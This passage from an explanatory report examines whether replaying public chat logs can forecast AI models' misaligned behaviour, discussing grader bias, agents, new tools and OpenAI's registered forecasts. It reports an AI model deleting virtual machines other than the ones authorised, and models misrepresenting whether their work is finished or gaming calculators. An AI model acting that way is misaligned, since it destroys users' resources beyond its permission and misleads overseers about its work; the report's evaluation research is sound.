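WildChat may work less well for other companies' models. Its users chose to talk to OpenAI's models, and those models wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. Another company's users might write more code or want a different kind of help.

Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. But Sheahan and Carroll had no rates from real use for the other companies, so this shows only that the two tests give similar results, and both could miss the same problems. They suggested that both may mostly measure general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions, rather than the rare, serious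 failures that Petri is meant to find. They also worried that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI models. Using o3 as the grader instead barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that WildChat can predict how agents behave. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six, so a few extreme misses may account for the larger figure. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't cover coding agents that work for hours.

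### New abilities and tools

Old conversations don't show what people will ask once a model can do more. Williams and colleagues say that new applications and new outside tools, among other things, could make future conversations different. They warn that their results for the GPT-5 series don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

Always-on agents are one example. OpenAI introduced agents of this kind, called "dots", in September 2026, and they run on GPT-6 Astra. A replayed chat starts from a message the user has just sent, but an always-on agent might act hours after the last message, when circumstances have changed. Chats contain few situations like that, however many of these chats a developer replays.

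A model can also get into new situations while doing a familiar task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user authorising GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). The model couldn't find machines with those names, so it chose three others, stopped the work running on them and deleted files. A less persistent model would probably have reported that the names were missing. Recordings of that model would not include the later steps, so a tool simulator would have to generate the results of those steps without recorded examples.

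OpenAI suspects that Sol goes beyond its instructions partly because it is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, which are common inside the company. System prompts that encourage persistence can strengthen the effect. Sol may therefore misbehave at a different rate for OpenAI's employees than for customers, who use other settings and prompts.

New uses matter more for rare failures than for common ones. Suppose 3% of the customer-service agent's work will involve a new tool. If its misbehaviour rate is 0.29% in ordinary work and ten times as high with the new tool, the overall rate rises only to 0.37%. But suppose the agent causes a serious loss once in a million ordinary cases and once in 10,000 cases with the new tool. The overall rate is then about four per million, and a forecast that left out the new tool would miss three quarters of the losses.

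Developers can use replay to forecast how a system will behave in familiar uses, and assess new uses separately. For a new tool, they can write tests to find its faults, but they need a limited release to learn how people use it.

### Forecasts that developers could get wrong

The most direct test of transfer is to forecast a new model's behaviour before its release, freeze the forecast and the grader, and publish the result even if the forecast was wrong. One success is weak evidence about the next release, so developers would need to repeat this with many models, at several companies and for different kinds of use.

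OpenAI did parts of this in 2026 with its registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, and it published the misses too.

OpenAI said in July that it couldn't fairly check its next forecasts, made in April for GPT-5.5, because its simulation pipeline had changed too much. It had forecast that GPT-5.5 would violate the harassment policy in 56 of every 100,000 replies. The new forecast, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was only 8.6 per 100,000, but when OpenAI replayed both models with the new pipeline, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the drop therefore almost certainly came from the change in measurement, not from a better model.

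OpenAI could avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old grader and running both it and the improved grader on the new model's real conversations. OpenAI says it will prioritise being able to check its forecasts in future system cards.

The July card also forecasts changes between models by comparing two simulations. For example, it predicts that Sol will produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and will misrepresent whether it has finished its work about 30% less often. These forecasts could be wrong if the simulation's error differs between the two models, as it did for the best robot policy in the reference world model. At OpenAI's significance threshold, about one in ten comparisons would look like a real change even if nothing had changed.

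For coding agents inside the company, the replay predicted that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use. This is encouraging because the replay predicted a change for the worse in a difficult setting, but it isn't a clean test. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees already using an early version of Sol, and the card doesn't describe a forecast that OpenAI finalized before that use began.

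For a claim about future releases, the number of past releases matters more than the number of conversations. Suppose a developer counts a release as a success if no forecast is off by more than a factor of five. GPT-5.4 would have counted as a failure because of its forecast for calculator hacking. Even if the next three releases succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the share of releases that fail would be 63%. After 20 successes in a row, it would be 14%. This calculation treats releases as random draws from one population, so it would be weak evidence about a model with very different abilities.

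A developer should report how accurate a "no change" forecast would have been. It should also list the kinds of use it left out, such as business accounts or agents, because success with ordinary chats doesn't show that the method works for them.

Other companies could replay the same WildChat sample with their own models, grade their real traffic in the same way, and publish the real and replayed rates for each category, all without sharing private conversations. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to measure how well public data predict their models' behaviour. If the ratio of real to replayed rates were similar across companies, outside evaluators could use it to correct their own estimates. If it varied widely, they would know not to apply OpenAI's error figures to other companies' models.
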